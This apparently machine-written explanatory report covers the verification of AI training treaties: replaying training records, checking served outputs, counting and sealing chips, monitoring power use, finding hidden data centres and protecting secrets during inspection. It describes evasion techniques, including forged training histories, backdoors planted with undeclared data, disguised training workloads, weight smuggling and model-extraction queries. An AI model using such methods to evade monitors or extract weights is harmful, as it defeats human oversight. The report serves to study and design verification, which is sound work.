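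How much small additions of undeclared data matter depends on the treaty. A party cannot double the computing behind a model by adding a little data to ten segments, so a limit on computing would still work. But a few undeclared examples may be enough to plant a backdoor, so a treaty that banned backdoors would need a more sensitive check.

A developer could also try to invent a different training history that leads to the same final weights. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described such an attack five months after the original proposal. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) explains that the attacker trains honestly for a short time, then designs data that makes a single training step produce the desired weights. A second convincing history would also let a developer deny having used particular data. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging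 Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out the resulting contradiction that a model both was and was not trained on the same examples.

Choi and colleagues' defence stops the developer from choosing the starting weights or the order of the data. The developer hashes every item in the dataset, combines the hashes with a number of its own, and hashes the result to get a seed. A public procedure turns the seed into random starting weights and a random data order. Changing even one letter of the data changes both. An attacker does not know what the weights will be when the model reaches a given item, so they cannot design that item to push the weights in a chosen direction. Choi and colleagues argue that forging a second training history would be extremely hard under these rules, but they have not proved it and call their methods an opening proposal.

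*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that keeps a more continuous record of training. It takes a fingerprint of the weights before and after every update and adds it to a signed chain, in which each entry depends on the previous one. It also replays 1 percent of the updates. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, the software detected added data that Choi and colleagues' statistical test could not reliably detect. For the 2-billion-weight model, training took at most 19 percent longer and used at most 11 percent more memory.

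If each update has an independent 1 percent chance of being replayed, the verifier will catch a developer that made 300 false updates about 95 percent of the time. A single false update would escape 99 percent of the time, so the verifier would still need to look for unusually large jumps. Liu and Sharma also assume that the developer cannot forge, extract or alter the program that signs the chain, even though it runs on the developer's own computers. This is risky because they built the system so that researchers could trust one another's results, and a government with skilled hackers would be a much more dangerous opponent. They describe a slower cryptographic alternative that would not depend on hiding the program.

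### When honest computers disagree

Even an honest replay may not reproduce the recorded weights exactly, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101 after rounding. AI chips split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can grow because each training step builds on the one before.

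The usual remedy is to accept small differences. If W₁ is the recorded start of a segment, W₂ the recorded end and Ŵ the end that the verifier reached, Choi and colleagues calculate

error = ‖Ŵ − W₂‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₁‖ + ‖W₂ − W₁‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. The segment passes if the error is below an agreed tolerance. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses a similar rule for fine-tuning. There the hashes must match exactly, since they show whether anyone has changed a file, but the recomputed numbers only have to be close.

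A strict tolerance leads to false accusations, and a loose one lets a cheater make small edits undetected. The parties would therefore have to measure how much honest replays differ on the chips they use, and agree on the tolerance before any dispute.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed the differences altogether in *OPEN-1B*. Their company, Gensyn, trained a model with 1.61 billion weights using software that performs every addition in the same order on any hardware. The software also calculates each random number from its position in the run, and feeds in the data in the same order however many chips are in use. Gensyn published a hash for each of the roughly 81,000 training steps and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on a consumer graphics card or an Apple computer and should get the same bits.

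The run took 29.5 days on 48 H100 chips. Training was about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software, and nearly seven times slower on a single machine with eight chips. A fivefold slowdown would extend the 17-day run in the example to almost three months. Donaghy and colleagues expect to reduce the slowdown, partly by calculating the hashes on the AI chips themselves. For now, few developers would accept such a delay unless their competitors had to accept it too.

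A verifier might instead imitate the developer's hardware. *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces the arithmetic of AI chips on an ordinary processor, so the developer does not have to slow down. According to *ReplayAudit* (2026), Hawkeye reproduces Nvidia chips' matrix multiplications exactly. Matrix multiplications make up much of the work in training, but a full replay involves other operations too.

The simplest option is for the verifier to use the same chips and software as the developer, but this may be impossible if the developer designs its own chips. In that case, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer rerun a segment itself and save checkpoints closer together. The verifier then picks one of the shorter pieces, and they repeat the process until a piece is small enough for the verifier to check on its own equipment.

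These systems are still far from what a treaty would require. In 2025 Scher and Thiergart estimated that partial replay was one to five years away. Researchers have since built working versions, but the largest model they trained has 2 billion weights, one-fiftieth as many as the model in the example.

### Why the verifier needs the code

A successful replay shows that the declared code turns one checkpoint into the next when it runs on the declared data, but not that the code trains a model. Baker and colleagues point out that the code could overwrite the weights with values that the developer had computed elsewhere. The verifier's computer would copy in the same values, so every replay would match perfectly even if the developer had never trained the declared model.

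Someone therefore has to read the code to confirm that each step calculates the model's error on the declared data and adjusts the weights accordingly. Counting operations also requires reading the code, because 6ND is an estimate for ordinary training and a program can do extra work on each token. The inspector has to check the data too, because a developer could disguise precomputed weights as training examples. Baker and colleagues say that testing for code and data built to fool a replay is an unsolved research problem.

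Legitimate training code often contains unusual instructions, so a simple ban on them would not work. For example, the code reloads old checkpoints after a crash and may change settings partway through. *OPEN-1B*'s code skipped ten steps in which the gradients were abnormally large. A reviewer has to tell such precautions apart from a trick, possibly in a very large program.

The review must also cover the libraries the code calls. Gensyn published its training code, but it says the library that makes *OPEN-1B* reproducible is proprietary. Liu and Sharma's software extracts the compiled program that updates the weights, so a replay runs exactly what the developer declared, but someone still has to decide whether that program is acceptable.

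The table sets out what a developer has to provide for each check, including the check on outputs described below.

| Check | What the developer hands over or opens |
|---|---|
| Fixing the record | Hashes of the data, code, settings and checkpoints, as training proceeds |
| Replaying a segment | The checkpoints at both ends, the optimiser's state, the segment's data, the code and the settings |
| Testing the model's memory | Every checkpoint, a sample of data from every segment, and some text kept out of training |
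| Reviewing the code | All of the training code and the libraries it uses |
| Checking outputs | The final weights, the code that runs the model, the random seeds, and selected requests and answers |

This goes well beyond what government testers are known to have received. Choi and colleagues suggest that the verifier might hold only hashes of the files, while the files go to an isolated computer that both sides trust. Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace some of the disclosure, but in *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider them too computationally demanding to cover the whole training of a large language model.

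### Reinforcement learning

Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or person scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Under a treaty that counts all the training behind a model's weights, the verifier must check this stage too. But the training data does not exist until the model produces it, so the developer cannot hash the whole dataset in advance to fix its order. Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, and Shavit also left the problem open.

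A partial fix is to commit to each batch of attempts as the model makes them, along with the random seeds, the environment's replies and the scores. The verifier can then replay the weight updates on the recorded attempts. It can also check that the model at that checkpoint would have produced those attempts, using the method for checking outputs described below.

The environment's replies are the hardest part to reproduce. If the model practised on programming exercises, the developer can hand over the exercises and the software that marked them. But if the model searched the live web or dealt with people, the verifier cannot get the same replies again. According to *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), hashes and an exact replay of the recorded environment can show that nobody altered a saved log afterwards, but not that the claimed training procedure produced it.

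*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) offers a possible remedy, proving that a verifier can efficiently check a computation that relied on an outside source if the source cryptographically signs each of its answers. For training, websites and other services would have to sign their replies. The signatures would also give little assurance if the party being inspected controlled the service, since that party could sign whatever it liked.

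Examining the finished model is a poor substitute for these training records. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) explains that a model learns little from questions it could already answer well, so those questions often leave only weak traces in its weights.

### Fine-tuning and compression

Any further training changes the weights, so the file no longer matches the declared model's hash. Experiments by Che and colleagues showed that even a small change can matter.

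A treaty could require a separate record for each fine-tuned version. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) commits to the dataset, the starting weights, the settings and the random seed. The hash of the starting weights ties the new version to the declared model. If the fine-tuning was brief, the verifier can replay all of it. For longer runs, *ReplayAudit* has the developer seal the loss and the size of the weight change for each interval, and studies how an auditor can use these figures to choose which intervals to replay.

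A developer can also fine-tune a model without changing the main file. With LoRA, the server can apply the changes when it runs the model, so the main file still matches its hash even though the model behaves differently. The verifier therefore has to account for everything the server loads.

Compression creates a similar problem, because storing each weight with fewer bits gives the file a new hash. An honest verifier who repeats the conversion may get a different file again. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) describes a pilot in which honest conversions of the same model produced three different files, none matching the published one. The paper recommends using conversion software that gives the same result on every machine. For the software studied, this required changing only one compiler setting and had a negligible effect on quality. Whoever converts the model would also sign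 a list of the inputs, including the hash of the original weights and details of the software and hardware. The verifier could then repeat the conversion and compare a single hash.

### Checking the model in use

The training record ends with a set of weights, and the verifier must still establish that the servers are running them. It can do this by recomputing a sample of the model's answers, but comparing only the text is unreliable because rounding differences can change a word, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model received the same prompt 1,000 times with randomness switched off and gave 80 different answers.

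Their method avoids this by checking an existing answer one token at a time. Many servers choose each token by giving every candidate i a score

ℓᵢ + T gᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the model's logit, T is the temperature and gᵢ is a random number calculated from a seed. The server picks the candidate with the highest score. A verifier with the weights and the seed can calculate the same scores, using the server's own text up to that point. If v is the token the verifier would have picked and c is the one the server claims to have picked, the discrepancy is

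δ = (ℓᵥ + T gᵥ) − (ℓ_c + T g_c).

When the tokens are the same, δ is zero. A small δ means two candidates were nearly tied, and rounding may have changed which one was chosen. A large δ suggests the server used different weights or settings. The verifier averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with the average from servers known to use the declared weights and settings.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this method on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. More than 98 percent of tokens matched when the server ran the model as declared. After 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from the declared one almost perfectly (AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect). A subtler change, compressing only the model's working memory, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

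The test worked less well when the server and the verifier used different chips. For the largest model, the basic version of the test could reliably detect a change of temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 after a few thousand tokens when the hardware and software matched, but not when the chips differed.

A model can read a finished answer three to five times faster than it can write one, so checking 1 percent of all answers would take about 0.2 to 0.3 percent of the computing used to produce them. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose running the check on a separate, isolated server so that it does not slow down the main ones. They used the method to look for stolen data hidden in a model's answers. On a model with 30 billion weights, it cut the rate at which a tampered server could smuggle data out by a factor of at least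 200, with a false-positive rate below 1 percent.

Even a test with a low error rate can produce false alarms when a verifier checks many answers. If the test wrongly flags 1 percent of honest answers, a verifier that samples 300 should expect about three false alarms even if the party has done nothing wrong. A flagged answer is therefore a reason to check more answers from the same server, and the parties would need to agree how many failures amount to a violation.

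These experiments also leave out the substitution a treaty verifier would worry about most, in which a state might use a model of the same size as the declared one, fine-tuned to differ only on military questions. Karvonen and colleagues tested compression, wrong settings and software faults. *IMMACULATE* (2026) tested for a company that saves money by swapping a model with 70 billion weights for one with 8 billion. The fine-tuned model and the declared one could give nearly identical answers on non-military subjects, so the verifier would have to sample the military requests.

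The operator must not know in advance which answers the verifier will check. At temperature zero the server picks the token with the highest logit, so the verifier doesn't need the seed and can already check models with public weights. But a dishonest operator could run the declared model only for requests at temperature zero and use another model for everything else. The verifier therefore needs to sample from all the real traffic, and it needs the seeds and the code that chooses the tokens.

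The verifier also needs assurance that the log of traffic is complete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre. The operator keeps the full text, and the verifier later picks hashes and demands the text behind them. The recomputation would run on a secure computer, so the inspectors would not have to read the messages. A government may still refuse to let its intelligence services' requests to the model be stored for inspection, and the check would then cover only its civilian use of the model.

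Operators can also send the verifier a compressed sample of the model's activations with each answer. Karvonen and colleagues used such samples to detect 4-bit compression from just two tokens, without the seed. The samples are useful for catching a degraded model, but they cannot prove that the declared model wrote the answer, because an operator could write any text, run it through the declared model and send the resulting activations.

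### Runs without a record

All these checks start from something the developer declared. If a party trains another model and keeps no record of it, every replay of the declared run will still succeed. To address this, Shavit proposes that AI chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they are holding, and that the developer be required to produce a training record that explains each fingerprint. This works only for chips the verifier knows about.

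*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests matching every publicly available model to a verified training run, on the grounds that if they all match, a large unverified run is unlikely to have taken place. This inference is reasonable for companies, which usually train models to sell them, but much weaker for a government that wants a model for its own use and has no reason to publish it.

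A party could also use a secret model to write the training data for a smaller, declared model whose own training stays within the limit. The declared model's training record would be entirely accurate, and a reviewer would find nothing wrong with the code. The verifier could demand to know which model wrote any machine-written data and ask for that model's training record. But the party could claim that people wrote the data, and the verifier would have no reliable way to disprove it.

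## Checking places and chips

A verifier can replay a training run only if somebody has declared it. To look for undeclared runs, the verifier has to start with the many chips that every large run needs, and the buildings with enough electricity and cooling to house them. Emptying a data centre takes much longer than deleting files, which a party can do in seconds.

At a known site, the verifier can compare the work the chips could have done with the work the party declared. Take a data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is about the peak speed of an H100. Chips in training fall well short of their peak, so assume 40 percent use. Together they perform

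10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

The 6 × 10²⁴ operations declared in the replay example would therefore take the chips about 17 days. In a 30-day month, the operator would have to explain the other 13 days, when the chips could have performed another 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Otherwise, a party could declare the first run accurately and use the remaining time for part of a forbidden one.

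### Counting and sealing the chips

An inspection would start with the party's list of chips. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors compare the unique identifiers on the chips with those on the list. Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If the operator had moved 500 of 10,000 listed chips elsewhere, checking 60 randomly chosen places where chips should be would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip.

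The count shows that the declared chips were there on the day of the inspection. An operator could cheat the count by borrowing chips from another site or by putting false identifiers on other hardware. Inspectors could make borrowing harder by visiting several sites at once. But reading identifiers would never reveal extra chips behind a false wall. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors look for hidden chips by checking the building against its plans, starting during construction, as nuclear inspectors do.

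Inspectors can use seals and cameras to monitor a site between visits. A numbered seal on a server shows whether anyone has opened the server, and a camera records who brings equipment in or out. But the operator might replace a broken seal with a copy, work in a camera's blind spot or substitute old footage for the live feed.

Ordinary repairs may be a bigger problem for seals on servers than forgery. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips. If even a tenth of these required a technician to open a server, staff would break about five seals a week. Inspectors would need video of each repair, or a colleague on site, to tell maintenance from tampering.

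### Measuring power

Inspectors can use a site's electricity consumption to check its chip count without relying on the operator's paperwork. Scher and Thiergart propose calculating how much power the declared chips should draw and comparing that with what the site uses. If a site with 10,000 declared chips draws enough power for 15,000, inspectors have good reason to look for undeclared chips.

Power readings are much less useful for establishing how much computing the declared chips did. The energy a chip uses per operation depends on the number format, the values it multiplies and its voltage, and the operator controls all three. Because a verifier has to allow for honest operators who run the declared work inefficiently, a dishonest operator can run that work efficiently and use the energy it saves for hidden work.

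Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much computation a cheat could hide this way, even from a perfect power meter. Using measurements from Nvidia A100 chips, they found that, in the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden operations equal to 1.16 times the most the machine could do in the declared number format. The hidden work can exceed that maximum because it may use a simpler format that runs faster.

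That figure is an upper bound, but they also found a way to schedule work that hid at least 0.41. At the 10,000-chip site, the same fraction would be about 4.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, slightly more than the declared run uses. When the verifier could also re-run the declared work and hold the operator to other restrictions, the bound fell as low as 0.059. A power meter is therefore a much better check on the amount of computing when the verifier can also re-run the declared work.

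Power use can also help show what kind of work the chips are doing. In training, they typically calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Answering users' requests doesn't produce this rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), also by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, tests a detector for it on simulated power data. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector caught at least 96 percent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The detector needs only a meter that takes two readings a second.

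Only one of eight disguises defeated the detector. It varied the amount of work per training step to an extreme degree and hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87 percent of the runs that used this disguise. In small-scale experiments, the disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computing to train an equally good model. Nobody has yet tested the detector on a real data centre, and other work with a regular cycle can also set it off.

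A probe closer to the chip picks up more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current to a single H200 chip ten million times a second. They could distinguish between training, running finished models and non-AI computing with 97 percent accuracy. Fitting and guarding a probe on every chip would take far more work than putting one meter on a building's power supply.

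### Cables and logs

A network tap is a device that reads the data passing through a cable. Baker and colleagues propose using taps to record a random sample of the data chips send one another, so that a verifier can check whether the sample fits the work the operator declared. The verifier can learn little from encrypted data unless the operator shares the key. The fastest connections sit inside or right beside the chips, where manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware to fit a tap. Taps farther from the chips are easier to install but miss much of the traffic.

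*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains a draft treaty, discusses limiting the speed of the connections between chips. Training across many chips depends on fast connections, so slow ones could leave a site able to answer requests but poorly suited to training. An operator could respond by using training methods that exchange data less often.

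Inspectors could also monitor the cables that leave the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a device that would hash all of this traffic and rewrite parts of each message that could carry a hidden signal, such as its exact timing. Optical splitters would let the inspected party see everything the device sends to the verifier. In June 2026 the device was only a design, and its inventors expected a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration model.

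Such a device would make it harder to send a secretly trained model out of the building by cable, but it would not prevent the training run itself. Someone could still carry the model out on a drive, so the site would also need guards and cameras.

Workload logs list which programs ran on which chips and when. Inspectors can use them to find gaps in the declared work, but an operator can falsify them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that H100 chips already count their own operations. Nvidia designed those counters for debugging, and software the operator may control can access them. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment in which readings from the chips identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy, but they report that accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest workloads when someone disguised them. Logs are therefore most useful when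 inspectors can compare them with a meter the operator does not control.

### Interviews and return visits

Interviews could reveal things that instruments miss. The technicians who install servers, the guards at the door and the engineers who schedule jobs should give consistent accounts. Several of them would have to tell the same lies to conceal a server hall or a false log. Baker and colleagues found 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, so a normal project has many possible witnesses. But a party could coach its staff, or give the forbidden work to a few people whom the inspectors never meet.

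On a single visit, inspectors can establish only what is at a site that day. If they come on one random day each year, they have about a 5 percent chance of arriving during a particular 17-day run. With 12 random visits a year the chance is 44 percent, and they would need 63 to reach 95 percent. Cameras and meters that operate all year are more practical than visiting every site more than once a week.

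Visits must also be unpredictable, because an operator with enough warning can move the evidence. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, makes this objection to an American bill against chip smuggling. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 lists "periodic on-site audits" as one way to check where exported chips are, but does not require surprise visits.

### Features built into chips

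Manufacturers could also build checks into the chips. With a feature called secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software, and that software could produce a signed record of everything the chip does. A chip could also count its operations against an allowance, or require regular permission from the verifier to keep working. Requiring permission would be especially useful against secret sites, because chips there would stop working when their permission ran out.

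None of this is ready for a treaty between rivals. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most, including secure counting of operations and built-in enforcement, were the least developed. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. Space on the chip is not the obstacle, since in one design 10,000 small security circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100.

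It is harder to make these features resist a government that owns the chips and can take them apart. Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips were unlikely to be robust enough. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in security technologies from Intel and its rival AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing just 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

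External meters and taps avoid that expense because inspectors can add them to existing chips. But precise measurements might require one for every chip, which would mean making, installing and protecting millions of devices.

### Could a party hide 10,000 chips?

All the checks so far apply to buildings the verifier knows about. A secret site would still need power, and Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, gives figures for estimating how much. An Nvidia server with eight H100s has a maximum rating of 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 per chip. In practice it draws about 80 percent of that, and cooling adds roughly another 60 percent. A site with 10,000 chips therefore needs about

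10,000 × 1.275 kW × 0.8 × 1.6 ≈ 16 megawatts,

which is as much as about 13,000 American homes. The cooling figure varies from 30 to 110 percent, so the total could be anywhere from 13 to 21 megawatts, a range that includes the earlier estimate of 14. Newer chips use less power for the same computing. On the same assumptions, the site would need about 10 megawatts with B200 chips and about 8.5 with liquid-cooled GB200s.

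A party can also use fewer chips and wait longer. The table shows the choices for a run of 10²⁵ operations, the limit in the hypothetical treaty. The descriptions of cooling equipment come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

| H100 chips | Time needed | Power with cooling | Usual cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 16 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant |
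| 1,000 | 9.5 months | 1.6 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 8 years | 160 kW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts if nobody tries to hide them. A building of around 2,000 square metres can hold 10,000 chips, and a row of cooling towers makes it stand out because few buildings that small have one. The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin. It comes from one image classifier, which recognised every site above that size in its sample but missed four smaller ones.

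A 16-megawatt site in its own building would therefore probably stand out, but a site doing the same computing on the newest chips would fall close to or below the limit. A party with 1,000 chips could break the treaty in nine and a half months, using a building that looks like a hospital from above.

A party could also hide a large site inside a facility that already uses a lot of power. Parshall assumes that the facility must use at least five times as much power as the hidden chips, or the extra demand would be noticeable. For a site with 20,000 chips, he found only about fifty industrial plants in the United States that were big enough, mostly refineries, chemical works, metal plants and chip factories. Inspectors could visit them all. There are more plants big enough to hide a site with 10,000 chips.

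Teague and colleagues consider the seabed a less likely hiding place than underground sites or disguised industrial buildings. They think a rich state could supply power and cooling to 100,000 chips under water, but could not easily make the constant repairs that a large training run needs. Building the site would also require large pressure vessels and cable-laying ships, which other states could track.

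A developer could also split a training run among many small sites, each of which trains its own copy of the model and occasionally exchanges updates with the others. Parshall estimates that a site with 16 chips would draw about 26 kilowatts, the same as 20 American homes. Electricity companies already find loads of this size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing power at up to 4,000 sites, which Parshall estimates drew 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility compared the power entering its lines with the total on customers' meters, and cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

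Small sites inside larger businesses are harder to find. In many of Parshall's scenarios, inspectors would have to make around 30,000 visits a year, about as many as the American workplace safety agency makes. His method also depends on data from electricity companies. The method could help a government find companies that break the treaty, but a government running its own secret sites could falsify the data or use off-grid generators.

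### Following the chips

Hiding a building is easier than making the chips to put in it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A treaty could therefore track new chips from the factory onwards.

Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. The 10,000-chip site would need only 1 percent of those. Knowing who owns a chip also does not establish where it is, and Epoch AI had identified the building for only 15 percent of the chips.

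Records can also be wrong about chips that seem accounted for. In March 2026 a co-founder of the server company Super Micro was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The case added urgency to the Chip Security Act, the bill Rehman criticised, which would require a way to check where exported chips are.

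One option in the bill is for a computer in a known place to send the chip a message and time the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance, unless someone has extracted its secret key and is answering from other hardware nearby. If a smuggler disconnects the chip, it cannot answer, and inspectors then know which chip to look for.

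The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Congress was still negotiating the bill in November.

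People who handle the chips may know more than is in the records. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). National intelligence agencies could also help. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from these agencies rather than through its own work. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on similar tips, and it would need the right to follow them up.

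### What arms inspectors could see and demand

Arms control agreements have given inspectors several rights that an AI treaty could copy. The table draws on the account by Wasil and colleagues.

| Arrangement | What inspectors could see | What they could demand | Possible use for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA seals | Whether anyone had opened or moved sealed nuclear material | To examine the numbered seals during visits | Seals on servers and storage rooms |
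| New START, between the United States and Russia | Warheads on deployed missiles, weapons on bombers, and proof that weapons had been converted or destroyed | Up to 18 inspections a year | Counting chips at declared sites |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical plants and their records | Routine visits, and "challenge" inspections at short notice if a state suspects a violation | Visits to suspected secret sites |

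New START limited the number of weapons, so its inspectors could learn a lot from a short visit by counting them. Inspectors at a data centre would need to know more than the number of chips, because the same 10,000 chips can serve customers one week and train a forbidden model the next. An older treaty, START I, also allowed continuous monitoring at certain facilities, which is closer to what a data centre would need.

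Challenge inspections address undeclared sites, but somebody has to suspect a particular place first. The nuclear test ban treaty, which has not entered into force, would let inspectors search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. A similar right in an AI treaty would help when intelligence points to a region but not a building. The inspected party might remove its chips before inspectors arrived, but the power lines and cooling equipment would be harder to remove.

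The comparison with nuclear material fails once a training run is over. Taking a kilogram of uranium from a store leaves the store a kilogram short, but copying a model leaves the original where it was. Even the 100-billion-weight model in the replay example would fit on a portable drive. Inspectors who find a secret site after the run has finished can seal or destroy every chip in it, but they cannot know how many copies of the model already exist elsewhere.

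Civilian use is the other major difference. Most large data centres belong to companies and hold their customers' data, whereas missiles belong to armed forces and inspecting a missile base does not interrupt anyone's business. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model here because its inspectors visit commercial plants that make chemicals with peaceful uses. The convention sorts chemicals into three groups by risk, and the riskiest are inspected more intensively. A verifier could similarly concentrate on the largest groups of connected chips. However, an operator can change what a chip does by loading new software, while a chemical plant usually needs physical changes to make a different product.

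### Has an AI institute had a right of entry?

No known published agreement or law has given UK AISI or its American counterpart a right to enter a developer's data centre. The American memoranda of 2024 are secret and could contain terms about visits, but public accounts of the work describe tests of models, which do not require entering the building that houses the chips. The European Commission has the power to demand access to a model's hosting infrastructure, but no public account describes its officials entering a data centre under that power.

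Britain's proposed power to inspect AI companies was not yet law in November 2026. In the United States, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December to monitor the safety of models, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies will choose and pay these auditors. This arrangement is very different from giving a foreign inspector the right to search a site for undeclared chips.

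Export rules come closer to such a right. Under its Blue Lantern programme, the US State Department checks what happens to American weapons after companies ship them abroad. The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department require audits at the places where foreign buyers keep their chips. Auditors could check whether the chips were still there, but the provision would not give them the right to find out which models had been trained on them.

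## Giving inspectors access without giving away secrets

A verifier who can replay training, read code and enter data centres is also well placed to steal secrets. The files needed to settle a dispute over a training run are the ones a competitor would most want. A government therefore has a serious reason to refuse inspection even if it has kept every term of the treaty.

### What a leak would cost

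Nobody can take back stolen weights. The 200-gigabyte model from the replay example would fit on a portable drive, and a thief who carried it out would have the full result of the training run.

Developers have lost weights this way before. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues cite the case as an example of accidental exposure, which can happen without espionage.

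Training methods are even easier to carry out of a building than weights, because an engineer can memorise how a developer prepares its data, and a search at the door won't detect that. In 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage over the alleged theft of information about the company's AI data centres. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers may also pass on know-how without meaning to.

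Inspections under a treaty carry more risk because the inspectors may come from a rival state, whose intelligence service would have strong reason to recruit one of them. A company can sue a tester who steals its secrets, and its government can prosecute the tester, but a state that suspects a foreign inspector of stealing may be able to do little more than expel them.

Even an interface that returns only scores can leak. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which both Charnock and colleagues and Hurel and colleagues cite, Nicholas Carlini and other researchers recovered part of a closed model by querying it. The weakness is in the model's last step, which calculates

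z = Wh,

where h is a list of activations, W is a fixed table of weights, and z holds one logit for each token in the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and h has 4,096 numbers. Every answer comes with 100,000 scores, but they all derive from 4,096 numbers. Someone who collects the full scores for 5,000 prompts will find at most 4,096 independent sets among them, and the rest are combinations of those. The count reveals the model's width, and the scores also determine W, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

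Deeper access makes the weights easier to calculate. If a tester can read the activations x that enter a table of weights inside the model and the values y = Wx that leave it, 4,096 independent pairs are enough to solve for the table, apart from rounding error. A tester who could do this freely at every layer would come close to having the model's weights.

Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts and rated the risks of seven kinds of access. They consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous. They also see serious risks in two kinds of access that a treaty verifier would need. Training data could help a rival rebuild the model's abilities, and an intruder's access to the computing infrastructure is hard to revoke. The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues say that some of the threats are hypothetical.

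### Testers have secrets too

A developer may accidentally train its model on test questions if stored prompts end up in the next training set. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 31 models that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of them, and another that found leaked questions inflate scores more in larger models.

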